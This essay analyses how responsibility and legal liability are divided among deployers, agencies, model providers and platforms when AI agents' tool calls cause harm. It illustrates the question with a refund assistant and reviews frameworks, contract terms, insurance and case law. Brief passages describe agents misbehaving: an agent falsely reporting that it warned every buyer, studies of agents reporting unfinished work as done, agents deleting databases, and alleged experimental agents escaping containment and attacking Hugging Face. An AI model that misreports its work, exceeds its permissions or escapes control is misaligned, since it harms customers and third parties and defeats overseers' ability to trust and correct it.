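A single owner is especially useful when one agent delegates work to another. Suppose the refund assistant asks a subagent to judge photographs of damaged pans, and the subagent approves a fraudulent claim. Under a scheme that assigns responsibility only by component, the retailer could spend days finding out whether the fault lay with the subagent, the assistant or the instructions passed between them. With an Agent Owner, the retailer knows from the start who must answer for the payment. The Cloud Security Alliance also defines chains of accountability for such delegation.

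The drawback is that the owner answers for actions it may have been unable to prevent. If a fault in the model provider's harness sends a refund twice, the retailer is accountable for the loss but can't repair the harness. With an Agent Owner, the customer knows whom to approach, but somebody still has to assign the individual controls. The Agent Owner is compatible with CoSAI's shared accountability if the two settle different questions. The agency and the provider can divide the duties for tool execution while the retailer answers to the customer for the refund.

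OpenAI's guide to agent security leaves responsibility for the outcome with the person or organisation that deployed the agent, and divides the controls according to who operates the software. With an enterprise-managed agent, the company runs the agent on infrastructure it controls and manages the credentials and access. The model provider serves the model and processes the data sent to it. With a platform-managed agent, the provider runs the harness, and responsibility for the security of the service, the infrastructure and the separation between customers "often shifts" to the provider. The company still decides who may use the agent, what the agent may access and when it needs approval.

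OpenAI's treatment of credentials is clearer than CoSAI's. If a platform stores a credential, the platform has to protect it and enforce the limits of the access it provides. The customer has to choose those limits and check that they work. If a thief steals the retailer's payment credential from the provider's vault, the provider has failed to protect it. If the credential works for all 20,000 orders when the task needs only one, the retailer and its agency have failed to limit it, assuming the payment company offers a narrower credential.

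Under the guide, customers are also responsible for connectors they manage, even when an agent on the provider's servers sends the request. Suppose the agency runs a small server between the model provider and the payment company to attach idempotency keys. If that server attaches the wrong key, the agency is responsible for the error, even though the provider's harness started the call.

### What governments advise

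Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) also says in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that the organisations that deploy agents, and the people who oversee them, remain accountable for what the agents do. Version 1.5, from May 2026, separates platform providers from the companies that build applications on their platforms. Its account of the supply chain also includes tooling providers, a category that covers the payment company.

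IMDA says a deployer that depends on others should make clear in the contract who has which duties, particularly on security, performance and data protection. If gaps remain, the deployer should reconsider whether the risk is acceptable. It should also ask suppliers for features such as narrowly limited access keys, a separate identity for each agent and logs of tool calls. If a supplier can't offer them, the deployer can look for another product, build its own or give the agent a narrower task. For example, a retailer whose platform keeps no record of tool calls could let the assistant look up orders and leave refunds to staff.

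In the same month, six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued joint advice, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026). Its advice on secure design is mainly for developers, its advice on development is for developers and vendors, and its advice on deployment and operation is for vendors and operators. It tells organisations to define legal accountability and ownership of risk in their own policies and to assign responsibility for errors clearly, but it doesn't name a single responsible party for each control.

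One of its rules, which applies to all of them, requires system designers or operators to decide when an action needs human approval, rather than leave that decision to the agent. An agency whose only approval rule is a line in the prompt saying "ask a person if you are unsure" has left the decision to the model.

The agencies also want organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. On a strict reading, this rules out the refund assistant, which reads customers' addresses and pays out money. Few retailers will follow the advice that far, but deciding whether a task suits an agent at all is still the deployer's duty, and no supplier can perform it for them.

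### Who wrote the frameworks

Companies that sell models and platforms helped write several of these documents, and they have an interest in how the duties are divided. OpenAI wrote its own guide. CoSAI credits contributions from Cisco, ServiceNow, Intel, Meta, Anthropic and IBM, among others, and people from Google and Amazon reviewed the text. The Frontier Model Forum, whose brief also divides the duties, represents AI developers.

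That interest is easiest to notice where the texts are vague. OpenAI's list of the platform operator's duties covers infrastructure, access and the separation of customers, but not how reliably the model follows instructions. The Frontier Model Forum calls agent security a shared responsibility and makes developers responsible for the underlying models, including continuing work against planted instructions. It describes in some detail what deployers "can" do, including sandboxing, narrow access and monitoring. It defines tooling and harness providers but lists no duties for them, even though it later calls the harness a natural place to enforce limits.

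The forum is right, however, that guidance should match the layers each party directly controls. If the forum applied this general principle to its own members, a developer that runs the harness would have to keep logs and enforce limits in it.

Suppliers' self-interest can't fully explain why the frameworks agree that deployers are responsible. Singapore's government and the six cyber security agencies sell no models, yet they also expect organisations to take responsibility for the risks of the agents they deploy. IMDA received feedback from more than 60 companies and case studies from several, so suppliers also had some influence on Singapore's framework. CoSAI gives its suppliers more accountability than one might expect, for weaknesses in the model and for highly autonomous agents.

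### Should most duties fall on the deployer?

The deploying organisation decides whether to use an agent and what the agent may do, and it benefits from the savings. It also knows things that no supplier can know, such as which refund claims are genuine. SiliconANGLE makes the same point about security products, whose vendors can't tell which of a customer's systems matter most. Customers also need somebody to approach, because a person with a broken kettle can't be expected to find out which company operates the harness.

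A deployer that is responsible for the outcome also has a reason to choose its suppliers carefully. If the retailer could blame the model provider for every wrong refund, it might give the assistant more access than the assistant needs.

However, the deployer often lacks the information and the power to prevent harm. ITPro's *Shared fate vs shared responsibility* notes that cloud customers lack oversight of a tool's underlying security, while providers lack oversight of how customers use it. Customers have even less oversight when a provider runs the whole agent. A small retailer can't inspect the harness, retrain the model or negotiate the terms of a large platform. The cloud model already has this weakness, and Cloud Security Alliance's *Burdens and Benefits of Shared Security Responsibility Model (SSRM) in Cloud Computing* acknowledges that the model's burdens fall particularly on customers.

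Suppliers can also fix some problems with far less effort than their customers can. Railway's delay on API deletions covered all its customers at once, including many who would not have built their own protection before losing data.

The arguments for holding the deployer responsible mainly support making it answer to the people affected and set the agent's purpose, but they don't support giving it every control. Requiring a retailer to prevent duplicate refunds achieves little if its payment company doesn't accept idempotency keys. It is better to assign each control to the party that can enforce it, and to require the deployer to check that each one is enforced.

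SiliconANGLE proposes a similar split and extends it to recovery, which the other frameworks treat more briefly. The vendor provides safe defaults, usable audit records and a way to restore its own product. The customer decides how much authority to delegate and who may declare it safe to resume business. They agree in advance on approval thresholds and on how to preserve evidence and contain incidents. For example, if a retailer's assistant issues faulty refunds overnight, the vendor can restart the assistant, but only the retailer can decide which refunds were legitimate.

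### The refund assistant under three arrangements

The table applies these frameworks to the retailer under three arrangements. Where CoSAI's responsibilities overlap, it assigns them to whoever can enforce the control. In the first arrangement, the agency runs its own harness and rents only the model. In the second, the model provider runs the agent and the agency configures it. In the third, the retailer drops the agency and subscribes to a finished refund assistant, whose vendor may rent a model from another company.

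| Control | Own harness, rented model | Provider-run agent | Finished product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool choice | Agency proposes, retailer approves | Agency proposes, retailer approves; provider keeps its catalogue and connectors safe | Vendor offers tools, retailer switches them on |
| Credentials | Agency stores and limits them | Provider protects them; agency limits what they allow | Vendor protects them; retailer grants the narrowest access on offer |
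| Sandbox | Agency builds and tests it | Provider builds it; agency configures it | Vendor |
| Approval rules | Retailer decides, agency builds the check | Retailer decides, agency configures the rule, provider enforces the pause | Retailer decides within the product's settings, vendor enforces |
| Stopping | Agency builds the switch, retailer decides who may use it | Provider supplies the switch, agency connects it, retailer decides who may use it | Vendor supplies the switch, retailer decides who may use it |
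| Logs | Agency records calls and links them to orders | Provider records calls; agency links them to orders | Vendor records everything; retailer secures access by contract |
| Model behaviour | Model provider answers for training and known weaknesses; agency for prompts and testing | The same, and provider also answers for changes to its harness | Vendor answers to retailer; model provider answers to vendor |

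In every column, the payment company has to check the credential, refuse refunds above the original price and, if it offers that protection, recognise repeated requests. The retailer is always responsible to its customers for the refunds. It should keep for itself the ability to revoke the credential at the payment company, which works even if the agent's own switch fails.

As the retailer moves from its own harness to a finished product, it and its agency build less and have to verify more. If the retailer has its own harness, the agency can read the code to check whether the harness compares the order in a refund request with the order under discussion. With a provider-run agent, the agency can add that comparison if the platform supports one. With a finished product, the retailer can do neither, so it has to test the product before buying, for example by asking for a refund on order 7741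 during a conversation about order 7714.

CoSAI suggests that customers get at least three things from an agentic provider: a description of how its agents behave, documentation of the override mechanism and an independent audit of its security controls. For agents at levels 4 and 5, it also expects a test of the emergency switch every month or after each deployment, regular reviews of permissions, and complete logs of actions. A small retailer won't have the staff to examine all of this, but it can ask for the date and result of the last switch test. If the vendor can't answer, it probably hasn't done one.

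Responsibility for the model's behaviour remains the hardest to assign. Nobody can promise that a model will never transpose two digits, so a model provider can reasonably be held responsible for testing, documentation and advance notice of changes, but not for every wrong number. The party that connects the model to a payment tool has to assume such errors will happen. That party is the agency in the first two arrangements and the vendor in the third.

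### When the platform is another team in the same company

Larger companies often have a central team that runs a shared AI platform for other teams. CoSAI counts internal infrastructure teams as platform providers, so in principle the division of duties stays the same. Suppose the retailer grows, replaces the agency with its own engineers and sets up a central team to operate the harness, the credential store and the logs. The refund team then takes on the agency's duties in the second column of the table. The central team takes on most of the provider's duties, while the outside provider remains responsible for the model.

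The internal division makes no difference to people outside the company. The customer who never got her £42 deals with one company. The refund team can't sue the central team for the loss, but one executive can settle a dispute that two companies might take to court. Staff can also combine the model's output, the order record and the payment reference without asking a supplier for its logs.

Lacking a contract is also dangerous, because nothing forces the teams to write down who does what. The refund team may assume that the central platform checks order numbers, while the central team assumes that each application does. In Amazon's Kiro incident, an engineer's permissions were too broad even though one company owned every part.

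IMDA describes how PwC Singapore divided duties for an internal system that drafts sections of research reports. A use case owner is accountable for human oversight and for whether the system is appropriate. A technology risk team advises on controls and access. A central group, the AI Factory, designs and maintains the application, selects the model, configures the tools, and monitors changes to the model. Subject specialists review each draft before anyone relies on it.

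The AI Factory does the work of both an application builder and a platform team. That is reasonable for drafts, because a specialist can correct a bad paragraph before it does harm. Most of the retailer's refunds go out without that review, and a central team is unlikely to know when a second claim on the same order is genuine. The refund team should therefore write the refund rules and the tests for a correct payment. The central team can refuse to connect any tool that moves money until a named person has supplied both.

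A central team can also enforce company-wide limits that no single application can apply to the others, such as the £1,000 daily cap on refunds. But the central team's mistakes can affect every application. If an update to the harness starts retrying failed requests without reporting the retries to the model, refunds, supplier payments and marketing emails could all go out twice. The central team should therefore test such an update with the refund team before releasing it to the others, and each team needs a way to stop its own agents without waiting for the central team.

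## Who is liable under contracts and the law?

The published frameworks are voluntary, so an agency isn't liable just because it ignores CoSAI's tables. After a loss, a court or arbitrator would look at the contracts between the companies and at the law that protects people who signed none of them.

### What the providers' standard terms cover

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, deal with agents most directly. They make customers responsible for whatever "dots and related agentic features" do on their behalf. Customers must set limits, review what the agents do, and take up payment errors with the bank or payment provider.

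That clause names OpenAI's own features and doesn't expressly mention agents that customers build through the API. The refund assistant falls more clearly under the general services agreement. Under the May 2025 version, the customer is responsible for all activity under its account, including activity by users of its application, and solely responsible for all use of the model's output. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks online terms, lists a newer version dated 1 January 2026, which still excludes indirect damages.

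Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* reach much the same result through general clauses. The customer is responsible for everything that happens under its account, and for deciding where a person should review the model's output. The customer agreement from AWS (2026) holds customers responsible even for activity they did not authorise, unless AWS's own breach caused it. The Responsible AI Policy from AWS (2025) extends this responsibility to "actions taken, and failures to take action". The service terms from AWS (2026) make customers "solely responsible" for transactions and disputes involving a preview service that passes payment messages between agents, wallets and sellers.

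| | OpenAI (May 2025) | Anthropic | AWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise about quality | The service matches its documentation in all material respects | None; "as is" | None; "as is" |
| Provider defends the customer against | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims |
| Customer defends the provider against | Claims related to its applications, its content or its breach of the agreement | Claims related to its data or to use that breaks Anthropic's rules | Claims concerning its use of the services, among others |
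| Cap on the provider's liability | 12 months' payments | 12 months' fees | 12 months' payments for the service that caused the loss |

A customer that wants compensation has to show that the provider broke a promise, and these contracts contain few promises about what a model will do. OpenAI's promise about its documentation could matter for tool calls. If the documentation guarantees that strict mode makes arguments fit the schema, and a refund call arrives with a word in place of the amount, the agency can argue that OpenAI broke its promise. It can't argue this when the model requests order 7741 instead of 7714, because the call still fits the schema.

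### When the cap is smaller than the loss

Suppose the refund assistant holds 5,000 conversations a year and each costs 6p in model fees, so the model provider earns £300. In the earlier example, a fault shared by forty runs led to £200,000 in payouts before anybody noticed. Even if the provider had clearly broken a promise, a cap of one year's fees would limit the claim to £300, or 0.15% of the loss. A British customer of Anthropic would also have to pursue the claim before an arbitrator in Dublin.

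The retailer may not even have that claim, because the agency holds the account with the model provider. If the agency has thirty similar clients, it pays the provider £9,000 a year, which is also the most it can recover from the provider. The retailer has to claim against the agency under their own contract. If that contract limits the agency's liability to the £15,000 it charges each year, the retailer bears at least £185,000 of the loss, minus whatever the recipients pay back.

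Anthropic's contract altogether excludes liability for lost profits, revenue and data, and AWS's does the same for the value of the customer's content. A company that lost its database as PocketOS did would struggle to recover its main loss from either. Whether wrongly paid refunds count as direct losses is debatable.

Services in beta have even lower liability limits. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* cap liability for these services, which include Claude Managed Agents, at $1,000 or 12 months' fees, whichever is less. A customer that pays $50,000 a year could recover at most $1,000 for a fault in Claude Managed Agents, even though Anthropic controls more of the software than when it supplies only a model. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement excludes all liability for beta services.

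The indemnities may matter more than the caps. An indemnity is a promise to cover somebody else's loss, and in all three contracts the cap doesn't apply to it. The lack of a cap helps a customer that faces a copyright claim over the model's output, but it can hurt the same customer badly when an agent harms an outsider.

Suppose a person injured because of the agency's application wins $500,000 from OpenAI. Because the claim relates to the agency's application, OpenAI could ask the agency to reimburse the full amount. If the agency claimed against OpenAI over the same fault, it could recover no more than a year's fees, unless it proved gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Courts often read indemnities narrowly when a company uses one to pass on the cost of its own negligence, so OpenAI might not get everything back. Anthropic's indemnity is written more narrowly, and doesn't apply to the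 extent that the claim arises from Anthropic's own breach or violation of law.

A small agency can't renegotiate these terms, but it can negotiate with the retailer. The controls from earlier sections help here because they can keep a loss under the cap. With a £1,000 daily limit on refunds and a nightly comparison of the accounts, a fault should cost one or two thousand pounds before somebody finds it, which the agency's £15,000 would cover.

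### What insurers exclude

A company's insurer may not pay the rest. In January 2026, new standard exclusions for generative AI became available to US insurers for general liability policies, which cover businesses against claims by outsiders. The exclusions were written by Verisk, whose ISO unit drafts policy wording that much of the US industry uses.

| Form | What it removes when generative AI is involved |
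|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Cover for personal and advertising injury only, such as defamation |
| CG 35 08 | Cover under separate policies for products and completed work |

The exclusions are optional, so a company has to check whether its insurer has added one. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for directors' liability, professional liability and similar policies. It applies to claims based on any actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI.

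For the refund assistant, an exclusion like Berkley's matters more. General liability insurance mostly covers injuries and damaged objects, and the standard US form doesn't count electronic data as tangible property. Even without an AI exclusion, this insurance probably wouldn't have paid for misdirected refunds or a deleted database. If the retailer sued the agency, the agency would normally turn to its professional liability insurance, which covers mistakes in a firm's services.

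By contrast, the Canadian company Armilla has sold insurance against AI failures since 2025, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London. A policy like this is useful only if its definition of failure includes a valid, authorised payment to the wrong person.

### Contracts that software agrees to

Suppose the invoice agent in OpenAI's earlier example renews the document-signing subscription for $6,000 without authorisation. The company would like to tell the vendor that no human agreed to the renewal.

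In the United States, that argument will usually fail. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), which every state except New York has adopted, defines an electronic agent as a program that acts or responds without a person's review. Two such programs can form a contract even if no individual knew what they were doing. Under the federal E-SIGN Act, a party cannot escape a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, provided that the law attributes the agent's action to that party.

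UETA's drafters explained this in 1999 by treating the program as a tool whose user is responsible for its results. They also foresaw programs that would learn and act autonomously, and left courts to adapt the definition. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential 2006 summary of US law, likewise classifies programs as instruments of the people who use them. A program can't legally be an agent because only persons can, so the company can't treat its software like an employee who exceeded her authority.

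The company might still plead a mistake. UETA's special rule for errors protects an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's electronic agent and gets no chance to correct it. A customer who types 10 pans instead of 1 could use it against the retailer. A company whose own agent makes the mistake has to rely on ordinary contract law, where a one-sided mistake usually helps only if the other party had reason to know of it or enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. An automated renewal at the normal price would give the vendor no reason to suspect a mistake.

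A contract made by software can stand even when the price is badly wrong. In *Quoine v B2C2*, a 2020 decision of Singapore's Court of Appeal, a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange led trading programs to trade at about 250 times the market rate. The exchange reversed the trades and lost in court. Because a program can't have knowledge in the legal sense, the majority considered what the programmer had known or expected when writing the program that profited, and found no sign that he had set out to exploit such an error. This test is harder to apply to a language model, because its developer doesn't write a rule for each price.

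### What the assistant tells a customer

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced fares for travel after a death in the family. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. It also linked to a page where the airline explained that it didn't accept such applications after travel. Moffatt bought the tickets and applied, but the airline refused.

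In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including its chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and rejected it. The tribunal found that Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care and hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the website against another. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees.

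The decision comes from a small claims tribunal and doesn't bind other courts. It also concerned a chatbot's statement rather than a tool call. If the retailer's assistant promises a refund that the rules forbid, the case is close to Moffatt's. If the assistant pays £42 to a stranger, nobody has relied on a false statement, so the tribunal's legal ground, negligent misrepresentation, doesn't fit. The tribunal's refusal to treat software as separate from the company using it probably applies to tool calls too, but the tribunal didn't decide that.

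The customer with the cracked kettle can claim the refund without relying on *Moffatt*. In the United Kingdom, a trader that has agreed to refund faulty goods must pay without undue delay, and within 14 days. If it pays the wrong person, it still owes the customer. The retailer can in principle recover the £42 from the stranger as a mistaken payment, although a stranger who has honestly spent it may have a defence.

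### Negligence and California's AB 316

People who have no contract with any of the companies usually have to rely on negligence. They must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused harm of a kind the law compensates.

Suppose the retailer sells a pressure cooker with a faulty lid and asks an agent to email a warning to all 500 buyers. The agent reports that it has warned everybody, but it skipped ten of them. One of the ten is burned and has $10,000 in medical bills.

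In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), the American judge Learned Hand set out a well-known way for courts to think about reasonable care. A precaution is reasonable if its burden *B* is less than the probability of the harm *P* multiplied by the loss *L*. If each of the ten buyers has a 1% chance of such a burn, the expected loss is 10 × 0.01 × $10,000 = $1,000. Comparing the list of buyers with the email service's record of sent messages might cost $100 of somebody's time. The retailer would have trouble defending its decision to skip that check, particularly now that several studies have found agents reporting incomplete work as finished.

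The same reasoning applies to each company separately. A court could find the agency careless for building an assistant that never checks its own emails, and the model provider careless if it knew of a serious defect and did not disclose it. Carelessness in training is much harder for an outsider to prove, because the outsider has no access to the provider's tests and would have to show that a different model would have sent the ten emails.

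In negligence cases, many courts refuse to compensate financial losses that don't follow from an injury or damaged property, unless the parties had a special relationship. A shop that loses business because an agent deleted its booking system might therefore have no negligence claim against the model developer, even if the developer was careless.

Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They may still dispute causation and foreseeability, raise other defences, and present evidence that somebody else was at fault.

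In a California court case like the PocketOS dispute, the companies that built or used the agent couldn't defend themselves by saying that it had acted on its own. Railway could still argue that the customer's token was too powerful, because that argument concerns another company's fault. AB 316 doesn't create any new liability, so a claimant who can't prove negligence or another legal ground still loses.

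Under comparative fault, the court divides responsibility by percentage. Suppose a California jury assigns 50% of the fault for the burn to the retailer, 30% to the agency and 20% to the model provider. For economic losses such as medical bills, each defendant is liable for the whole amount, so the injured woman can collect all $10,000 from whichever company can pay. For pain and suffering, each owes only its own percentage. If the agency pays the $10,000, it can try to recover $7,000 from the other two, but the caps and indemnities in their contracts can affect how much it gets.

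### Can a software supplier be the deployer's agent?

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's recruitment software. He was rejected every time, and sued Workday instead of the employers. Workday replied that it only supplied software.

In July 2024, a federal court in California allowed *Mobley v. Workday* to proceed. US anti-discrimination statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agents. The plaintiff alleged that employers had delegated part of their traditional job of screening applicants to Workday, whose software rejected some and advanced others. If that is true, Workday acted as their agent and can be directly liable. The court contrasted this with an employer using a spreadsheet to filter applicants, where the spreadsheet's maker takes no part in the decision. In May 2025, it allowed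 applicants aged 40 and over to join a collective claim for age discrimination. Neither ruling decided whether Workday had discriminated against anyone.

"Agent" here means the company Workday, not its software, so the ruling is compatible with the view that a program is a tool. The ruling is relevant to tool calls because it distinguishes supplying a tool from taking over a decision. A vendor whose finished product decides which refund claims to accept is in Workday's position, while a model provider that only serves a model to the agency looks more like the maker of the spreadsheet.

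But the theory depends on the wording of the employment statutes. No similar statute treats the supplier of a refund assistant as if it were the retailer. Claimants have a better chance of extending the theory to vendors whose agents screen tenants or borrowers, if the relevant law also covers those who act for a landlord or lender.

### Product liability

Under product liability, an injured person has to prove that a product was defective and caused the harm, but not that its maker was careless. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states have to put into national law by 9 December 2026, explicitly counts software as a product, including AI systems and software used over the internet. It applies to products placed on the market after that date, and the 1985 directive still covers older ones.

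Several of the new rules address problems that agents cause. A manufacturer remains liable for defects that arise after the sale from updates or learning under its control. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and may presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. They can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. If a component was defective, the claimant can sue its manufacturer as well as the maker of the whole product. The directive also overrides contracts, including terms of service, that limit a company's liability to the injured person.

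However, the directive covers much less of the damage that tool calls cause. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property and loss of data.

| Harm | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An agent permanently deletes a family's photographs | Yes, if a defect caused it | Private data |
| An agent deletes a company's booking database | No | Business data, and the claimant is a company |
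| A £42 refund goes to a stranger | No | Purely financial loss |
| An agent signs a person up for a costly subscription | No | Purely financial loss |

Proving a defect is also difficult when a model is generally reliable. Under the directive, a product is defective if it doesn't offer the safety that people are entitled to expect. This is easier to show for an agent that deletes files without warning than for one that misreads a digit once in 10,000 cases. A claim may be stronger if it is based on a missing confirmation step rather than on the model's error. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a companion proposal that would have made it easier to bring fault-based claims over AI, so claims outside the directive depend on each country's own law.

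US courts are less settled on whether software is a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over the chatbot service Character.AI proceed, but only where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. The families and the company later settled, so no appeals court ruled on the question. US product liability law also usually excludes purely financial losses.

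### Duties under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates conduct and doesn't give victims a right to compensation. It distinguishes between the provider, which develops an AI system or has one developed and puts it into service under its own name, and the deployer, which uses the system in its work. If the retailer serves customers in the EU, it may be both, because it commissioned the assistant from the agency and runs it under its own brand. A vendor that sells the same finished assistant to many shops under its own name would be the provider.

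| Who | Main duties | Apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Providers of general-purpose models | Documentation, information for companies that build on the model; safety duties for the most powerful models | 2 August 2025 |
| Providers of systems that talk to people | Make sure people know they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Providers of high-risk systems | Risk management, automatic logs, a design that allows human oversight, accuracy and security | 2 December 2027 |
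| Deployers of high-risk systems | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, keep logs for at least six months | 2 December 2027 |

The high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the European Parliament and the Council agreed that year to postpone them. They agreed on a longer delay, to 2 August 2028, for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

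High-risk systems include those that select job applicants or assess people's credit, but a refund assistant is not one of them. The retailer's main duty under the Act is therefore to tell customers that they are talking to a machine. The Act doesn't require it to cap refunds or compare order numbers. If the retailer later used the assistant to assess customers' credit, the heavier duties for high-risk systems would apply.

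A breach can still affect a claim for damages. Under the Product Liability Directive, a court must presume that a product is defective if it violated mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the harm in question. A provider whose agent lacked the required logs would face that presumption and also lack the evidence it would need for its defence.

### California's suit against OpenAI, and a federal proposal

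On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. No court has tested the allegations in the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. The complaint alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models, without their usual safeguards, in an environment with exploitable flaws. It also alleges that hundreds of agents then attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, and that OpenAI found out only when Hugging Face told it. The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as a distraction.

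*California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (Katz, 2026) reports a further allegation that experimental agents escaped containment more than 80 times. The state also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigations, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026).

California is suing under its unfair competition law and for public nuisance, which lets a state act against conditions that harm the public. It is asking for penalties and court orders, and Hugging Face would have to bring its own case to get compensation. The suit is also a poor guide to who pays when a customer's agent goes wrong, because OpenAI developed the models, ran the agents and set the task, and no retailer or agency had chosen the tools. A ruling on what a developer should have foreseen could still help later claimants, who would otherwise have to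 prove this themselves.

A discussion draft in Congress, the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, as Transformer reports in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). The proposal has one Republican backer so far. Its reach would depend largely on how "unintended" is read. If the assistant refunds the wrong order, neither the retailer, the agency nor the developer intended it, so a broad reading would make the developer liable even if a single line of the agency's code could have prevented the error. A narrower rule could exclude harm that results mainly from a customer's choice of tools or permissions.

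### Who should pay?

The usual economic argument places liability on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. Suppose an error costs each of 100,000 customers £1,000 a year. Each customer could prevent it by adding a check for £300, or the model provider could prevent it for everybody by spending £5 million, which is £50 per customer. The provider should then prevent it, and having to pay for the losses otherwise would give it a reason to. With order numbers, the same argument places liability on the agency, because it can add the missing check far more cheaply than the model provider can train the error away.

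Supporters of deployer liability also point out that a provider who paid for every wrong refund would become an insurer for careless customers. It would charge careful retailers more to cover the careless ones, or ban payment tools. A provider that earns £300 a year from the assistant can't reasonably take on a £200,000 risk it can't control. This argument supports the caps in the standard terms better than it supports the uncapped indemnities, which can make a customer pay for a fault that only the provider could have found.

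The case for developer liability is strongest where the deployer can't pay or couldn't have known the risk. An agency with £15,000 in the bank can't compensate people for a £200,000 loss, and liability beyond what it can pay gives it no further reason to be careful. Developers have the tests that show how often a model exceeds its instructions. If only deployers are liable, a developer that withholds those results risks little beyond some customers and its reputation.

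Making both companies liable protects the injured person best, since she can claim from whichever one can pay. The drawback is that the companies then spend years suing each other over how much each owes, with each holding only part of the logs. But that burden falls on the parties who chose the tools, wrote the contracts and could have kept better records.

For injuries and lost private data, it is therefore better to make the developer and deployer jointly liable to outsiders, then divide the loss between them according to fault. For misdirected refunds, it makes sense for the deployer to pay first, because it sets the limits and can usually bear the loss. In either case, the division by fault only works if contracts don't override it. If a law made developers liable to the public but let them recover the full amount from their customers through an indemnity, victims could sue the developer,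 but the customers would still bear most of the loss.
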